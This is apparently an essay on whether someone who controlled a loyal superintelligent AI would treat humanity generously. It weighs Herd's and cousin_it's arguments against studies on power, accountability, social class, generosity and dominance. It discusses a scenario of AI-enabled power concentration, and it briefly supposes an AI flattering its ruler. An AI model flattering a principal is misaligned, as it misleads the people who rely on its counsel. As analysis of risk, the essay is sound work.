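Herd grants that powerful people have modestly worse temperaments than average. But he says most of them care for their children and pets and attempt some charity, and they rarely torment anyone for its own sake because they are too busy competing with rivals. He thinks the saying that power corrupts describes a real pattern in history but is wrong about the cause. More power has almost always brought fiercer competition for it. A king could be tortured and killed along with his family if he lost his throne, so he had strong reasons to be brutal while he held it. Herd thinks competition and fear make people worse and that secure power "probably purifies" them.

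He assumes that circumstances shape people's conduct more than we tend to think, and that over time they change character too. A ruler with a loyal superintelligent AI and no rivals would live in safer circumstances than anyone before.

Such a ruler would also have little practical reason to hurt anyone. Herd blames most of the suffering under dictatorships on greed, ignorance and incompetence. Under Khrushchev, for example, a regional party chief promised to triple meat production and slaughtered so many animals that he crippled production in later years. A loyal AI would have predicted this and had no career to protect by keeping quiet. The same AI could make the ruler's subjects "wealthier than kings" if he asked.

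The ruler would then have centuries to think. He might begin by making everyone celebrate him with a weekly holiday. But he would hear critics call him a tyrant and a buffoon, and Herd expects him to ask his AI whether they were right. The AI would flatter him only if he told it to, and remembering that he had would make it harder to fool himself. Herd thinks most people would eventually favour freedom and welfare for others, while keeping a great deal for their own projects.

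Herd puts the risk of a truly horrible person in control at 1 to 10 percent, though he is very uncertain. By "purify" he means that a ruler's values become more consistent with one another. This would improve someone with slightly more goodwill than ill will, but someone with more ill will could become worse. So if Herd is right, secure power makes it even more important who wins.

### cousin_it's case against it

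cousin_it thinks the past is a better guide than Herd allows. Rulers have usually treated people worse when their power over them was more absolute and less accountable. He compares how one ruler treated two peoples: Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time. Leopold's temperament can't explain the difference, because he was the same man in both places. cousin_it thinks the gap in power explains most of it.

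A ruler with advanced AI wouldn't need to exploit anyone's labour, but cousin_it doesn't find this comforting, since the early United States didn't need Native Americans either. A ruler with plenty to spare might prefer to spend it on new creatures more to his taste. Even one who wanted to help everybody could force his religion or ideology on them.

In cousin_it's view, the AI probably wouldn't restrain the ruler either. Rulers have always wanted advisers who agree with them, and he sees the same wish in the US government's demand not to be restricted by Anthropic's AI. A ruler with a flattering AI could withdraw into his own world and come to see other people as less important or less real.

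If there were several such rulers, cousin_it expects the ones who care least about ordinary people to win, because helping people uses up resources that could go into competing. This disadvantage grows with the length of the competition. Suppose one ruler reinvests all output, while another gives away 1 percent and reinvests the rest. By the time the first ruler's economy has doubled ten times, the second's has doubled 9.9 times and is about 7 percent smaller. After a hundred doublings it would be half the size. A 7 percent disadvantage would matter only in a close contest, and the generous ruler could avoid it by waiting until he had won before giving anything. Herd expects any such contest to be short, since nobody can keep building weapons forever without using them.

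Herd and cousin_it agree more than their statements suggest, since both would rather nobody built an AI that obeys one person. Herd defends concentrated power as the least bad option because he is more afraid of a world in which many people have AI that can invent new weapons. cousin_it thinks defences would improve along with the weapons.

### Whether cruelty is mostly a means to an end

If rulers are cruel mainly because cruelty gets them something, a ruler who already has everything should have little use for it. Tom Davidson made a similar point about people with dark traits.

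The Leopold example fits both accounts, because he ran the Congo for its rubber and greed explains his conduct there as well as the power gap does. The Congolese were both more profitable to abuse and less able to resist than the Belgians, and we can't tell from one case which difference mattered more. The American example fits Herd's theory because the settlers wanted land and so had a practical reason to drive out or kill the people living on it. But it also suggests that people whose labour nobody needs may still be in the way. A controller who wanted to use every star could want the Earth's resources too, and so have a similar reason to remove the people living here.

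Herd's main example is serfdom in imperial Russia. He says nobles squeezed their serfs for money, most harshly when they faced ruin, and were seldom sadistic. He says that everything he knows about the period came from asking two AI models, so a historian would need to check the example before it counts for much. He also thinks sexual exploitation was probably not rare, and neither fear nor a shortage of money explains that. Herd replies that a ruler who wasn't very sadistic would prefer partners who liked and respected him. The nobles presumably had the same preference, and it doesn't seem to have protected the serfs.

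Experiments can vary how secure a leader's position is while keeping everything else the same. In *The essential tension between leadership and power*, Maner and Mead (2010) told some group leaders that their position was permanent and others that roles might change depending on how everyone performed. In a third condition, everyone had equal authority. All participants had answered questions about how much they enjoyed having authority over people, which Maner and Mead call dominance motivation.

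Maner and Case's *Dominance and Prestige* describes how these leaders treated a subordinate they learned was especially good at the task. Leaders with high dominance motivation whose position was insecure had that person time the others with a stopwatch instead of directing or building the puzzle. When they had to send someone away, they sent away the skilled person and kept an inept one. In another experiment, they withheld most of the best clues from their own group. Leaders with equally high dominance motivation did none of this when their position was secure.

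Later experiments from the same laboratory found similar behaviour. Dominance-motivated leaders in insecure positions placed their chairs about 5 inches from a skilled subordinate, apparently to keep watch, and about 25 inches away when authority was equal. They also isolated skilled subordinates from potential allies in the group. Maner and Case conclude that unstable power may corrupt more than absolute power does, which is close to Herd's thesis.

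This is the best experimental support Herd has. The secure leaders could help their group without endangering themselves, much as a controller could share without noticeable sacrifice. Even the leaders who loved authority helped. However, the experimenters had told the leaders that their role was to help the group do well, and were there to see whether they did. A controller would have no such instructions or supervision.

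Another result fits Herd's theory less well. Maner and Mead report that the selfish behaviour also disappeared when the group competed with a rival group. The outside threat gave leaders a reason to make good use of their most talented people. So some kinds of competition make leaders treat their own followers better, and a ruler without rivals would lose that incentive.

Research in workplaces also links insecurity to selfishness. Wisse, Rus and colleagues (2019), in *Fear of losing power corrupts those who wield it*, asked 159 Dutch supervisors whether they feared that subordinates were undermining them or after their jobs. One subordinate of each supervisor then rated how often the supervisor did things like taking credit for other people's work. The correlation between fear and this behavior was 0.28, and it was 0.41 in a second study of 56 teams. Causation could partly run the other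 way, since supervisors who take credit for other people's work have reason to fear their subordinates.

To test whether fear of losing their position makes leaders more selfish, Wisse and colleagues asked 387 American supervisors to imagine running a marketing team. Those who read that their staff were trying to take their position said they would act more selfishly than those who read that their staff supported them, by about 0.45 standard deviations. The difference was about 0.67 standard deviations in a competitive company and small enough to be chance in an uncompetitive one. These results fit Herd's view, but the disloyal staff in the story were also slacking off and sabotaging their boss, so some supervisors may have wanted revenge. Fear also accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in the supervisors' answers, so other causes of selfishness could explain much more of it.

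### Safe, and answerable to nobody

A ruler's security usually conflicts with his accountability, because if nobody can remove him, nobody can make him explain himself. Herd's argument relies on the good effects of security, while cousin_it's relies on the bad effects of a lack of accountability.

Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg (2012), in *Leader power and self-serving behavior*, found that powerful leaders acted less selfishly when they had to account for their actions. "Leader Power, Accountability, and Self-serving Behavior", a chapter of Rus's doctoral thesis, describes an experiment of this kind with 82 business students. Each led three computer-simulated subordinates and divided 420 points between the team and themselves. Some leaders could fire or reprimand people, while others could only give feedback. Some were also told that the experimenter would interview them afterwards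 about why they divided the points as they did. Powerful leaders took more for themselves when they expected no interview. Expecting one made less difference to leaders with little power.

These leaders had no rivals for their position, so fear of losing it can't explain why the unaccountable ones took more. This counts against the idea that security is enough to make powerful people generous. The accountability was also very mild, since the interviewer had no power to punish anyone and claimed to care only about the leaders' reasons.

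In another experiment in the thesis, 203 people imagined leading a company team and decided how much money to take for themselves. Powerful leaders took about €204,000 on average when their subordinates had no say in how the company was run, and about €109,000 when subordinates had a say. Leaders with little power took about €116,000 even when subordinates had no say. But when Rus first asked leaders to consider their subordinates' point of view, everyone took relatively little, regardless of how much power they had or whether subordinates had a say.

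That last result partly supports Herd. A good AI adviser could describe the lives of a ruler's subjects more vividly than any experimenter, and might partly substitute for the accountability that other leaders face. But the ruler would have to want to listen, whereas the participants were following an instruction. They were also dividing imaginary money, and sharing it took more sacrifice than sharing would require of a controller.

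Power doesn't seem to push all leaders in the same direction. *Leader power and leader self-serving behavior* (Rus, van Knippenberg and van Knippenberg, 2010) reports two experiments and a survey in which powerful leaders relied more on their own beliefs about what a good leader does. They took more if they thought leaders should enjoy the benefits of their position, and less if they thought leaders should serve the group. Leaders with less power gave more weight to how well they had performed compared with their subordinates. This agrees with the earlier evidence that power frees people to act on motives they already have. Once a controller had power, their beliefs about what they were owed could matter more than how safe they felt.

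### Whether security ends the wish for status

One commenter pointed out that many people are already almost completely safe, yet still worry about what others think of them. A dictator with nothing to fear might therefore keep trying to control people's opinions of him. Herd called this a good point, but replied that social anxiety is much milder than the fear that a usurper will torture your children, and that the easiest way for a ruler to win approval would be to give people what they want. The ruler could also have his AI make everyone admire him, but Herd doubts that this would satisfy somebody who wanted real approval.

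The experiments on insecure leaders tested whether leaders would protect their rank. A ruler without rivals doesn't need to protect it, so the experiments don't settle whether he would be kinder. Someone who agrees with the statement "I like to give orders and get things going" may enjoy giving orders just as much when nobody can take the job away. In the earlier algebra, a controller who keeps others poor because he fears they will catch up has less reason to do so once they can't. But if he enjoys being richer than they are, his positional preference stays just as strong.

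The commenter seems to have the stronger argument. People in rich and peaceful countries are physically safe but still seek status, and there is no obvious reason why more safety would change that. A ruler who seeks status need not be stingy, because wanting admiration can also lead to generosity. But Herd can't assume that security would leave a ruler with no motive except goodwill.

### Whether reflection would improve a ruler's values

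The modest version of Herd's argument is that if most rulers have even slightly more goodwill than ill will, they could tell their AI to make people's lives better and leave the details to it. This doesn't require anyone to become a better person. The more ambitious version, in which centuries of reflection make the ruler good, depends on the ruler actually reflecting.

Another commenter argued that comfort makes people complacent. People often improve morally because something has gone wrong and they have run out of easier ways to feel better, but a ruler with superintelligent AI would never run out of distractions. The commenter compared him to a three-year-old who gets everything he asks for and matures only if he asks to. Such a child probably wouldn't become the best version of himself, and it isn't clear that an adult with unlimited power would either.

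Unlimited time helps less than it seems to. Suppose, for illustration, that a ruler has a 1 percent chance each year of starting to reflect seriously on his values. He would then have a 99 percent chance of starting within 500 years. But the commenter points out that he might first ask for some other change to himself that prevents him from ever reflecting. If the chance of that is 2 percent a year, the probability that he ever reflects is only 1/(1 + 2), or one in three, even if he lives forever. A long life guarantees reflection only if the ruler never makes such an irreversible change.

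The result would also depend on the AI. An AI that kept pointing out contradictions in the ruler's opinions might turn him into the kind of person Herd imagines. The commenter thinks an AI could just as easily lead him to Confucianism, Christianity or Scientology, and he might be happier for it. Herd concedes that leaders tend to surround themselves with flatterers, double down on bad decisions and avoid people who raise painful questions. He expects this to tempt them to order their AI to flatter them too, much as cousin_it had said.

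There is a little direct evidence on how power affects moral thinking. *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2021) reports that leaders' moral reasoning was less principled when they had power over more followers, with some sign that this made them more selfish. If having a few more followers has this effect, having billions of subjects might be bad for reflection. But the leaders had neither a superintelligent adviser nor centuries to reconsider, so the result weakens Herd's argument without refuting it.

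### Dictators who stayed in office

Long-serving dictators seem to govern worse than new ones, which is evidence against the idea that time in power improves rulers. *The dictator effect* (Papaioannou and van Zanden, 2014) found that the longer dictators had been in office, the lower economic growth was, the higher inflation was, and the worse their countries' institutions became. The pattern was strongest in young states and in Africa and the Near East.

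Papaioannou and van Zanden offer two explanations. One is that dictators get bad information because people are afraid to tell them the truth, a problem honest AI could solve. The other is the "winner effect", in which success changes the dictator's personality, and AI might make this worse by bringing him more success. *The Dictator Effect*, an earlier version of the research, suggested that long-serving dictators become increasingly corrupt, perhaps because they have less time left. A ruler whom AI could keep alive for centuries wouldn't have that reason to loot the country.

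So even if long rule causes bad government, we would need to know which explanation is right before applying the finding to a controller. Growth and inflation are also poor measures of kindness, because a well-meaning dictator with bad advice could ruin an economy.

Grier and Munger (2006) used data from 134 countries between 1950 and 2003 and found a different pattern for whole regimes, which may outlast any one ruler. Growth in autocracies rose rapidly until the regime was around 35 years old, and then fell. The early rise could mean that rulers behave better once their regime is established, as Herd would predict, but it could also mean that investors dislike upheaval. The later fall is harder for Herd to explain, unless old regimes become insecure again.

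### Why no past ruler settles the question

Herd's theory predicts that power makes people worse up to some point and better beyond it. He thinks every ruler in history has been below that point, because none could prevent their own death and all depended on soldiers, officials and workers who might turn on them. Evidence that rulers behaved worse as they gained power is therefore consistent with his theory, but so is almost anything else a past ruler could have done. The improvement he predicts would appear only under conditions nobody has yet experienced.

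People have nearly complete and secure power over their pets and small children, and Herd notes that most treat them well. But love for one's children is a special case, and people choose their pets and have bred them to be good company. cousin_it worries that a ruler would likewise choose or create his own favourites, who might not include the rest of us.

A controller might also never feel secure. He would have to believe that his AI was loyal, that nobody had secretly made it loyal to someone else, and that no rival was secretly building a better one. Someone who had just won by deceiving a board or a government would know how such deception works. He might need many years to stop worrying, and until then other people would have only what a frightened ruler chose to give them. Herd agrees that the period before a ruler's values settle could be rough.

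## Wealth, social class and generosity

A controller would be far richer than anyone alive today, and wealth might affect how people share even if power didn't. Giving away $1,000 is easier for a rich person than for a poor one, so we might expect the rich to give more. But poor people often depend on their neighbours and so have good reason to be helpful, while rich people can pay for what they need and may stop noticing others. The cheap-sharing argument relies on the first effect. If the second were stronger, a controller's wealth would make them less inclined to share, even though they could easily afford to.

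Most studies of this question measure social class, usually by combining income, education and job prestige. In some, participants rank their own social class instead.

### Sweets, crossroads and dice

The idea that rich people are less kind owes much to the psychologist Paul Piff and his colleagues. Their paper *Having less, giving more* (2010) reported four studies in which lower-class people were more generous than upper-class people. Lower-class participants gave more points to a stranger in a dictator game and favoured donating a larger share of salary to charity. They also trusted a stranger with more points in another game, and spent more time helping a lab partner who arrived late. The paper attributed the difference to greater compassion and a stronger belief in equality among lower-class people.

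*Higher social class predicts increased unethical behavior* (Piff, Stancato and colleagues, 2012) reported seven studies in which upper-class people behaved less ethically than lower-class people. In two of them, observers stood near Californian roads and rated each passing car from 1 to 5 by its make, age and appearance. Drivers of higher-status cars were more likely to cut in front of other drivers at a crossroads, and to drive on when a pedestrian was waiting to cross.

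The other studies involved questionnaires and laboratory tasks. In one, participants played an employer negotiating with someone who wanted a long-term job, knowing that the job would soon disappear. Upper-class participants said they were less likely to tell the candidate. In another, a computer showed each participant five dice rolls that always added up to 12, and reporting a higher total gave them a better chance of a cash prize. Upper-class participants tended to report higher totals than they had seen.

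One experiment changed how high people felt they ranked. Some participants compared themselves with the people who have the least money and education and the least respected jobs, while others compared themselves with those who have the most. The experimenter then offered them sweets from a jar supposedly meant for children in a nearby laboratory. Those made to feel higher in rank took 1.17 sweets on average, and the others took 0.60.

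Piff and colleagues think upper-class people behave worse partly because they view greed more favourably. When lower-class participants first listed three benefits of greed, they became about as willing as upper-class participants to say they would steal cash or take bribes at work. If briefly thinking about the benefits of greed can remove the class difference, that difference may come more from attitudes people pick up from those around them than from money itself.

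These studies had small samples, with only five cars in the lowest category of the pedestrian study. *A Large Scale Test of the Effect of Social Class* (Korndörfer, Egloff and Schmukle, 2015) cites a calculation by Francis that the chance of all seven 2012 studies succeeding was only about 2 percent, even if the effects were real, so unsuccessful studies or analyses may have gone unreported. Also, people who steal sweets, cheat at dice or break other rules may still be willing to share.

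### Surveys of whole countries

Korndörfer and colleagues looked for the same pattern in large, representative population surveys. Their eight studies covered donations, volunteering, everyday helping and a game played for money. Upper-class people mostly gave or helped more, and no study found the negative relation between class and generosity that Piff's work would predict.

Korndörfer and colleagues' data on donations also explain why many people believe that the poor give a larger share of their income. Some earlier researchers had looked only at households that gave something. Poor households that donate often give a fairly large share of their income, but many poor households give nothing, and leaving them out makes the poor look more generous than they are. Among 32,090 American households, 44 percent had donated to charity during the year. The share of income given fell with social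 class over most of the range when only those donors were counted, but rose when all households were included. The contrast was similar among 9,363 German households, and in both countries the odds of giving anything roughly doubled with each standard deviation increase in social class.

Households in both countries gave away only about 0.4 percent of their after-tax income on average. If a controller with $10,000 trillion a year gave away the same share, everyone on Earth would get about $5,000 a year. But the German figures include gifts to churches and cultural causes, so not all of the donated money went to people in need. Upper-class donors may also give more because they get larger tax deductions, an incentive that a controller whom nobody can tax would not have.

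Volunteering, which doesn't depend on tax deductions in the same way, also mostly rose with social class in a survey of 37,136 people in 30 countries. The relation was weak or absent in some countries, such as Denmark and Sweden, and slightly curved in a few others. Everyday helping, such as carrying a stranger's shopping, rose a little with people's objective class but not with the class they felt they belonged to.

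The game is better evidence than a survey answer because players could lose real money. Each German player started with 10 points worth one euro each, and any point they passed to a stranger was worth two euros to the stranger. Players passed about half their points on average, and those one standard deviation higher in class passed almost half a point more. The first player had a selfish reason to be generous, since the stranger might give something back. The class difference was nearly the same among second players, who had no such reason.

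### Letters from a grandfather

Survey answers may exaggerate the generosity of people who care about looking generous. *Higher socioeconomic status does not predict decreased prosocial behavior* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Stoop, 2021) avoided this problem by testing people who didn't know they were in an experiment. The researchers deliberately misdelivered envelopes to 180 rich and 180 poor households in a Dutch city. Average wealth was about €2.5 million in the rich households and about €27,000 in the poor ones. Each envelope was slightly see-through and held a postcard from a grandfather to his grandson and either a banknote or a bank-transfer card that only the grandson could use.

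Rich households returned 81 percent of the envelopes, and poor households returned 38 percent. Some poor households may have kept the banknotes because they needed the money. But poor households also returned only 48 percent of the transfer cards, which were worthless to them, compared with 86 percent for rich households.

Andreoni and colleagues checked several other explanations. All but one of 85 correctly addressed envelopes arrived, so postal workers in poor districts weren't keeping the letters. Most tenants in social housing knew they could put a misdelivered letter in a public mailbox. Poor households returned about the same proportion of transfer cards when the postcard said that the grandson was struggling to pay his bills, so a belief that he was better off than they were probably wasn't why they kept the cards.

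A shortage of money seems to have mattered. Poor households became about 8 percentage points less likely to return an envelope with each week after payday, while rich households showed no such trend. After Andreoni and colleagues allowed for this and for distance to a mailbox, rich households were still 31 percentage points more likely to return a transfer card. They couldn't tell whether wealth, education or something else explained the remaining gap. In a similar earlier test, *The Misaddressed Letter Experiment*, Leigh and Leigh (2018) also got more letters back from affluent neighbourhoods.

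Returning a letter is a good example of help that requires almost no sacrifice, since people estimated that it would take them three minutes. The rich households also did it in private, so they weren't trying to impress anyone. But the letter belonged to someone else, and a person who is scrupulous about other people's property can be just as firm about keeping their own. A controller would probably see the wealth that AI produced as their own.

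### A small average with large exceptions

*Social class and prosociality* (2025), a meta-analysis by Junhui Wu and colleagues, pooled 1,106 results from 471 studies with more than 2.3 million people in 60 societies. It found a correlation of 0.065 between class and prosocial behaviour or intentions. At that strength, about 52 percent of people in the upper half by class would also be in the upper half by prosociality, compared with 50 percent by chance. The correlation for income alone was 0.061, according to *Supplemental Material for Social Class and Prosociality*. Class is therefore almost no help in predicting how kind a particular person will be, but the average is at least slightly reassuring about the effects of being better off.

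The correlation was stronger for behaviour that used up money, time or other resources (0.079) than for intentions (0.039). Wu's team thinks this is because people of different classes have similar goals but differ in the resources they have to act on them. If so, in terms of the earlier algebra, the rich put about the same weight on others as the poor do but have more to give. This would fit the cheap-sharing argument, which doesn't depend on wealth making anyone kinder.

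Less encouragingly, the correlation was 0.065 for behaviour that others could see but only 0.016 for private behaviour, a difference similar to the one Zhu and colleagues reported for power. Wu (2025), in *People from Higher Social Classes are Slightly More Prosocial*, a summary from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, cautions that only a few studies addressed this and suggests that upper-class people may care more about the reputation they gain from public generosity. The Dutch letters are a strong exception, since the rich did much better even though nobody was watching.

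The method of measurement mattered even more. The correlation between class and prosocial behaviour was 0.104 when people rated themselves or were rated by acquaintances. When researchers observed the behaviour, it was 0.016, which could easily be due to chance. Boasting probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because ratings by parents, teachers and colleagues gave about the same result as self-ratings. But those raters may think too well of people with good manners and good jobs.

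The difference could also come from what researchers are able to observe. They observed much of the behaviour in laboratories, where the correlation between income and prosocial behaviour was 0.008, compared with 0.086 in daily life. Laboratory tasks can't easily capture a donation to a food bank or a year of volunteering. Still, the laboratory result makes it hard to argue that wealth gives people a general wish to share, because such a wish should also affect behaviour in the laboratory.

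### Helping strangers from far away

An average near zero could hide two opposite effects. In *Integrating the sociocultural and economic effects of social class on prosocial behavior* (2026), Stark, Tröster and Van Quaquebeke argue that working-class people are more helpful face to face because they tend to see themselves as closely connected to others, while upper-class people are more helpful when help is expensive because they have more money. If so, Piff could be right about some situations and his critics about others.

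To test this, Stark and colleagues reanalysed 245 of the studies in Wu's meta-analysis, using only actual behaviour and objective measures of class. The correlation between class and helping was 0.12 when helping required money but no contact with the recipient, as with a donation. It was about 0.02 when helping involved contact, whether or not it required money. Upper-class people were therefore barely more helpful than others in face-to-face situations, but on average they were never less helpful, so any cultural effect was just strong enough to cancel the effect of money.

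Their German survey data suggest that the cultural effect may be very small. Stark and colleagues estimated that feeling less dependent on outside forces reduced the time upper-class people spent caring for others by 0.003 hours per working day, or about 11 seconds, for a difference in class of slightly more than a standard deviation. They measured this feeling with a single question, about whether "how my life is going depends on me", so the true effect could be larger.

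A controller who paid everyone an income would be giving money to strangers, the kind of giving in which upper-class people compare most favorably with poorer people. This is partly because poorer people can't afford to give. The comparison shows that having money helps people give it, but it is weaker evidence of how giving changes when someone who already has plenty gets a thousand times more.

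Stark and colleagues also varied wealth directly, on a very small scale. They gave 958 people either $0.50 or $2 at random and let them share it with a partner who had nothing. People with $2 shared $0.68 on average (34 percent), and people with $0.50 shared $0.20 (40 percent). Since chance decided who got more, the extra money must have caused the larger gifts, although the richer group gave a slightly smaller share of its money.

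Half the participants had a partner who could reject the offer, leaving both with nothing. These participants shared $0.52 on average, compared with $0.36 for those whose partner had no say. Participants therefore gave some of the money to get their partner's consent, which a controller wouldn't need. Even so, those who had $2 and a partner with no say gave away more than a quarter of their money.

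### Millionaires, law students and the Giving Pledge

The wealthy households in the Dutch letter experiment were millionaires on average, but the experiment measured whether they returned letters, not whether they gave away money. In *Giving behavior of millionaires*, Smeets, Bauer and Gneezy (2015) tested giving directly with games played by people who had at least €1 million in the bank. When matched with people on low incomes, the millionaires gave more in a dictator game than in a game where the recipient could punish an unfair offer. They also gave more than participants in any earlier study of this kind.

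This experiment is some of the best evidence for the cheap-sharing argument. The millionaires could give without noticing the loss, the recipients were poor and powerless, and most of the usual selfish reasons for generosity were absent. But the millionaires knew researchers would see their choices. They may also have treated the money as a windfall from the experimenters, which is easier to give away than money from their own accounts.

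Fisman, Jakiela and colleagues (2015), in *The Distributional Preferences of an Elite*, studied students at Yale Law School. These students weren't necessarily rich, but many of them would go on to hold powerful positions. They played a series of dictator games in which the researchers varied how much the other person gained for every dollar the student gave up. Compared with a varied sample of Americans, the students put more weight on their own earnings. They also cared more about making the combined payment as large as possible and less about making the two payments equal.

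A preference for large totals might make a controller more willing to share if they thought in terms of wellbeing. A dollar does far more for a poor person than for someone with trillions, so moving it to the poor person increases total wellbeing but leaves the total amount of money unchanged. A controller who cared about total output might prefer to reinvest everything and tell people that they would all be better off eventually.

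In 2010, Bill Gates, Melinda French Gates and Warren Buffett launched the Giving Pledge, in which very rich people promise to give away most of their wealth during their lifetimes or in their wills. The promise is not legally binding. In *The Giving Pledge at 15* (2025), the Institute for Policy Studies, a left-leaning American think tank, examined the original American signatories. The combined wealth of those who were still billionaires had more than doubled since they signed, after adjusting for inflation. The institute counted only one living couple in the original group, Laura and John Arnold, as having fulfilled the pledge. Most of the money the group had given went to private foundations, which donors often control.

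The signatories can still keep their word through their wills. They may also have given away enormous sums while getting richer. Suppose someone has $10 billion that grows by 8 percent a year, and gives away $500 million at the end of each year. After 15 years they will have given away $7.5 billion and have about $18 billion left, so they will still be well short of giving half.

The foundations are more relevant to a controller's motives. A billionaire who moves money into a foundation can no longer spend it on personal luxuries, but often still decides who gets it. This suggests that many rich people find it easier to give up money than control. A controller with the same preference might pay for everyone's food and housing but refuse to give people an income that didn't depend on the controller's approval.

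Signatories of the Giving Pledge are probably more generous than other billionaires, most of whom never signed. Some founders of AI companies have made similar promises, but the pledge's record is a reason not to assume that the founders will act on them quickly.

### The amount given and the share given

People often disagree about whether the rich are generous because some are thinking of the amount given and others of the share of income. In American figures quoted by Korndörfer and colleagues, donating households in the lower income groups had an average income of $10,531 and gave 4.3 percent of it, or about $450. Those in the highest group had an average income of $158,388 and gave 2.1 percent, or about $3,300. The richer households gave about seven times as much money, although the poorer ones gave a larger share of their income.

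The cheap-sharing argument depends only on the amount given. If a controller gave 2.1 percent of $10,000 trillion, everyone on Earth would get about $26,000 a year. It wouldn't matter to the recipients that a poor family gave twice as large a share of its income.

But the amount could still be disappointing if the share kept falling. In these figures, income rose fifteenfold between the two groups while the gift rose only about sevenfold. If that pattern continued up to $10,000 trillion, the controller would give about 0.003 percent, or $37 a year for each person. In the $100 million trillion economy, each person would get about $32,000 a year. In the earlier algebra, the controller's η would be about 0.74, so their own appetite would level off too slowly for modest growth to make everyone comfortable.

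The $37 is not a reliable forecast, because it extrapolates from two groups of ordinary households to a fortune billions of times larger and uses only households that gave something. When Korndörfer and colleagues included everyone, the share given rose with social class instead of falling. The calculation does show that data on today's donors are consistent with anything from a pittance to a comfortable income for everyone, so they don't settle whether the rich are generous enough.

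### How far these findings reach

High social class is not the same as power. A successful surgeon has money and education, but still has to pay taxes, obey the law and get along with colleagues. Even billionaires depend on employees, customers and courts. Wealth might make people a little more generous under these constraints but have a different effect without them.

Most of the research also can't separate the effects of money from the effects of everything that comes with it. Kara-Yakoubian (2025) points out in *Wealthier people are slightly more prosocial, according to large meta-analysis* that many of the studies in Wu's meta-analysis only measured correlations, and that most took place in rich Western countries. Upper-class people may help more because of their education, or because helpful people do better in their careers. If so, giving the same people more money wouldn't make them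 more generous.

The largest problem is scale. The controller with $10,000 trillion a year would receive roughly four billion times as much annually as the average rich household in the Dutch experiment owned. Even the millionaires in these studies had things they couldn't afford, richer neighbours, and children whose future they might worry about. Someone who controlled the world's wealth would have none of these reasons to hold on to money, but could have ambitions that no millionaire has been able to consider.

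## Dominance and prestige as routes to the top

*Two Ways to the Top* (Cheng, Tracy and colleagues, 2013) uses Warren Buffett and Henry Ford II to show that people can reach the top in very different ways. Buffett, one of the founders of the Giving Pledge, has a reputation for steering his executives gently and trusting their judgement. Ford, who ran the Ford Motor Company from 1945 to 1980, humiliated his employees and told those who contradicted him, "My name is on the building." He is an imperfect example because his grandfather founded the company, but many people without such family connections have risen by frightening others.

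The distinction between dominance and prestige comes from the anthropologists Henrich and Gil-White (2001), in *The evolution of prestige*. People gain rank through dominance when they use force, threats or control over what others need, and through prestige when others freely defer to them for their skill, knowledge or generosity. If winning an AI race takes prestige, many people must have thought the winner worth following, but if it takes dominance, the winner may have succeeded without anyone thinking so.

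### Why people defer to someone they don't fear

Other animals settle rank largely through dominance. Henrich and Gil-White think humans developed prestige as well because we depend heavily on learning from one another. Copying a good hunter is much easier than working out how to hunt, but a good hunter has limited time for pupils. People therefore compete for his company by deferring to him, and newcomers who can't yet judge hunting skill can copy whoever seems most popular.

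People defer to a prestigious leader in exchange for something, and they can stop. Cheng argues in *Dominance, prestige, and leveling* that such a leader has to keep offering something in return, such as teaching, getting people to cooperate or contributing to joint efforts. A dominant leader only needs to be able to hurt people who can't easily leave. So we would expect prestige to favour skilled and generous people, and dominance to favour people who are willing to threaten others and good at it.

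However, *Social and economic consequences of prestige and dominance* (Redhead, Hurtado Manyoma and colleagues, 2025) describes prestige as deference that typically depends on a person's ability to benefit others. Someone can have that ability and use it only when doing so benefits them. *By Reverence, Not Fear* describes how the "Big Men" of Melanesia attract followers through skill and wealth, organise them to produce more, and share the surplus, which attracts more followers. It also notes that prestigious leaders sometimes start exploiting the people who admire them.

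A Big Man who is generous gets back at least as much as he gives, because his followers produce the surplus. If machines produced it instead, sharing would bring him only admiration and the pleasure of helping.

### Lost on the moon

Cheng and colleagues tested whether both routes work within the same group. They put 191 Canadian students into 36 same-sex groups of four to six strangers. Each student first privately ranked 15 items, such as oxygen tanks and signal flares, by how useful they would be after a crash landing on the moon. Each group then had 20 minutes to agree on a ranking, and every member would get a $5 bonus if it scored well. Afterwards the students rated one another from 1 to 7 on statements about dominance, such as "I am afraid of him/her", and prestige, such as "I respect and admire him/her".

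Students considered both dominant and prestigious people influential. Their ratings of influence correlated 0.68 with dominance and 0.57 with prestige. The same students supplied all these ratings, so a student's general impression of someone could have affected every answer. But two outside observers who watched the videos also found both kinds of people influential.

Dominance and prestige predicted actual influence equally well, but only weakly. Cheng and colleagues compared each student's private ranking with the group's final one, and the closeness of the match had a correlation of 0.17 with each trait. On average, the two rankings differed by a total of 38 places across the 15 items. Each extra point of dominance or prestige, relative to the rest of the group, brought them about 4 places closer. The measure is noisy because a student whose private ranking happened to be conventional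 would seem influential even if they had said nothing.

Prestigious students were also well liked, while dominant students were on average neither liked nor disliked. Being liked had no relation to actual influence (r = 0.02). If people spent more than 20 minutes with a bully, they might come to dislike him or her and might decide to leave.

Students in these groups had little to fear from each other, since the average dominance rating was 2.3 out of 7 and no student could punish another. The experiment therefore mostly shows that pushy people can win arguments. Cheng and colleagues point out that some earlier experiments found no benefit from domineering behaviour, but that the people acting domineering in them posed no real threat. Somebody who controls most of the world's advanced computer chips would pose a real threat. The long-term study of American graduates, in which intimidation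 increased people's power and unhelpfulness reduced it, also fits the idea that dominance and prestige are separate routes to the top.

More recent work broadly supports the theory. *The interpersonal and intrapsychic functions of the pride expression* (2026) reports that dominance and prestige both raise people's rank in industrial and small-scale societies, although it cites researchers who disagree.

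### The people who take each route

Cheng and colleagues summarise earlier studies in which people rated as dominant tended to be aggressive, narcissistic and Machiavellian, while those rated as prestigious tended to be agreeable and conscientious. Prestigious members of university sports teams were more altruistic, and prestigious men in a small Amazonian society were better hunters, more generous and had more allies. Some of this could be a halo effect, since people may call someone generous because they already admire him.

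Leaders who rise through dominance also seem to treat subordinates differently from those who rise through prestige. In Maner and Mead's experiments, leaders who enjoyed having authority over people held back talented subordinates when their own position was insecure. Carrier Management (2016), an insurance trade magazine covering research from the Kellogg business school, reports that leaders motivated by prestige are good at getting teams to innovate, but that their wish to be liked makes them soften their criticism and occasionally go along with the team against their better judgement.

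That weakness could be useful in a controller. Paying everyone an income would be popular, so a controller who still wanted to be liked might do it even if he thought the money would do more good elsewhere.

Dominance and prestige are strategies, and the same person can use both. A teacher may frighten some pupils and inspire others. In the moon experiment, students' dominance and prestige were almost uncorrelated (0.01), so whether people feared a student could not be predicted from whether they admired him. If the two are independent in general, about one person in 100 will be in the top tenth for both, so a contest that requires people to be admired at one stage and feared at another would still have plenty of suitable candidates.

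### When people choose the dominant candidate

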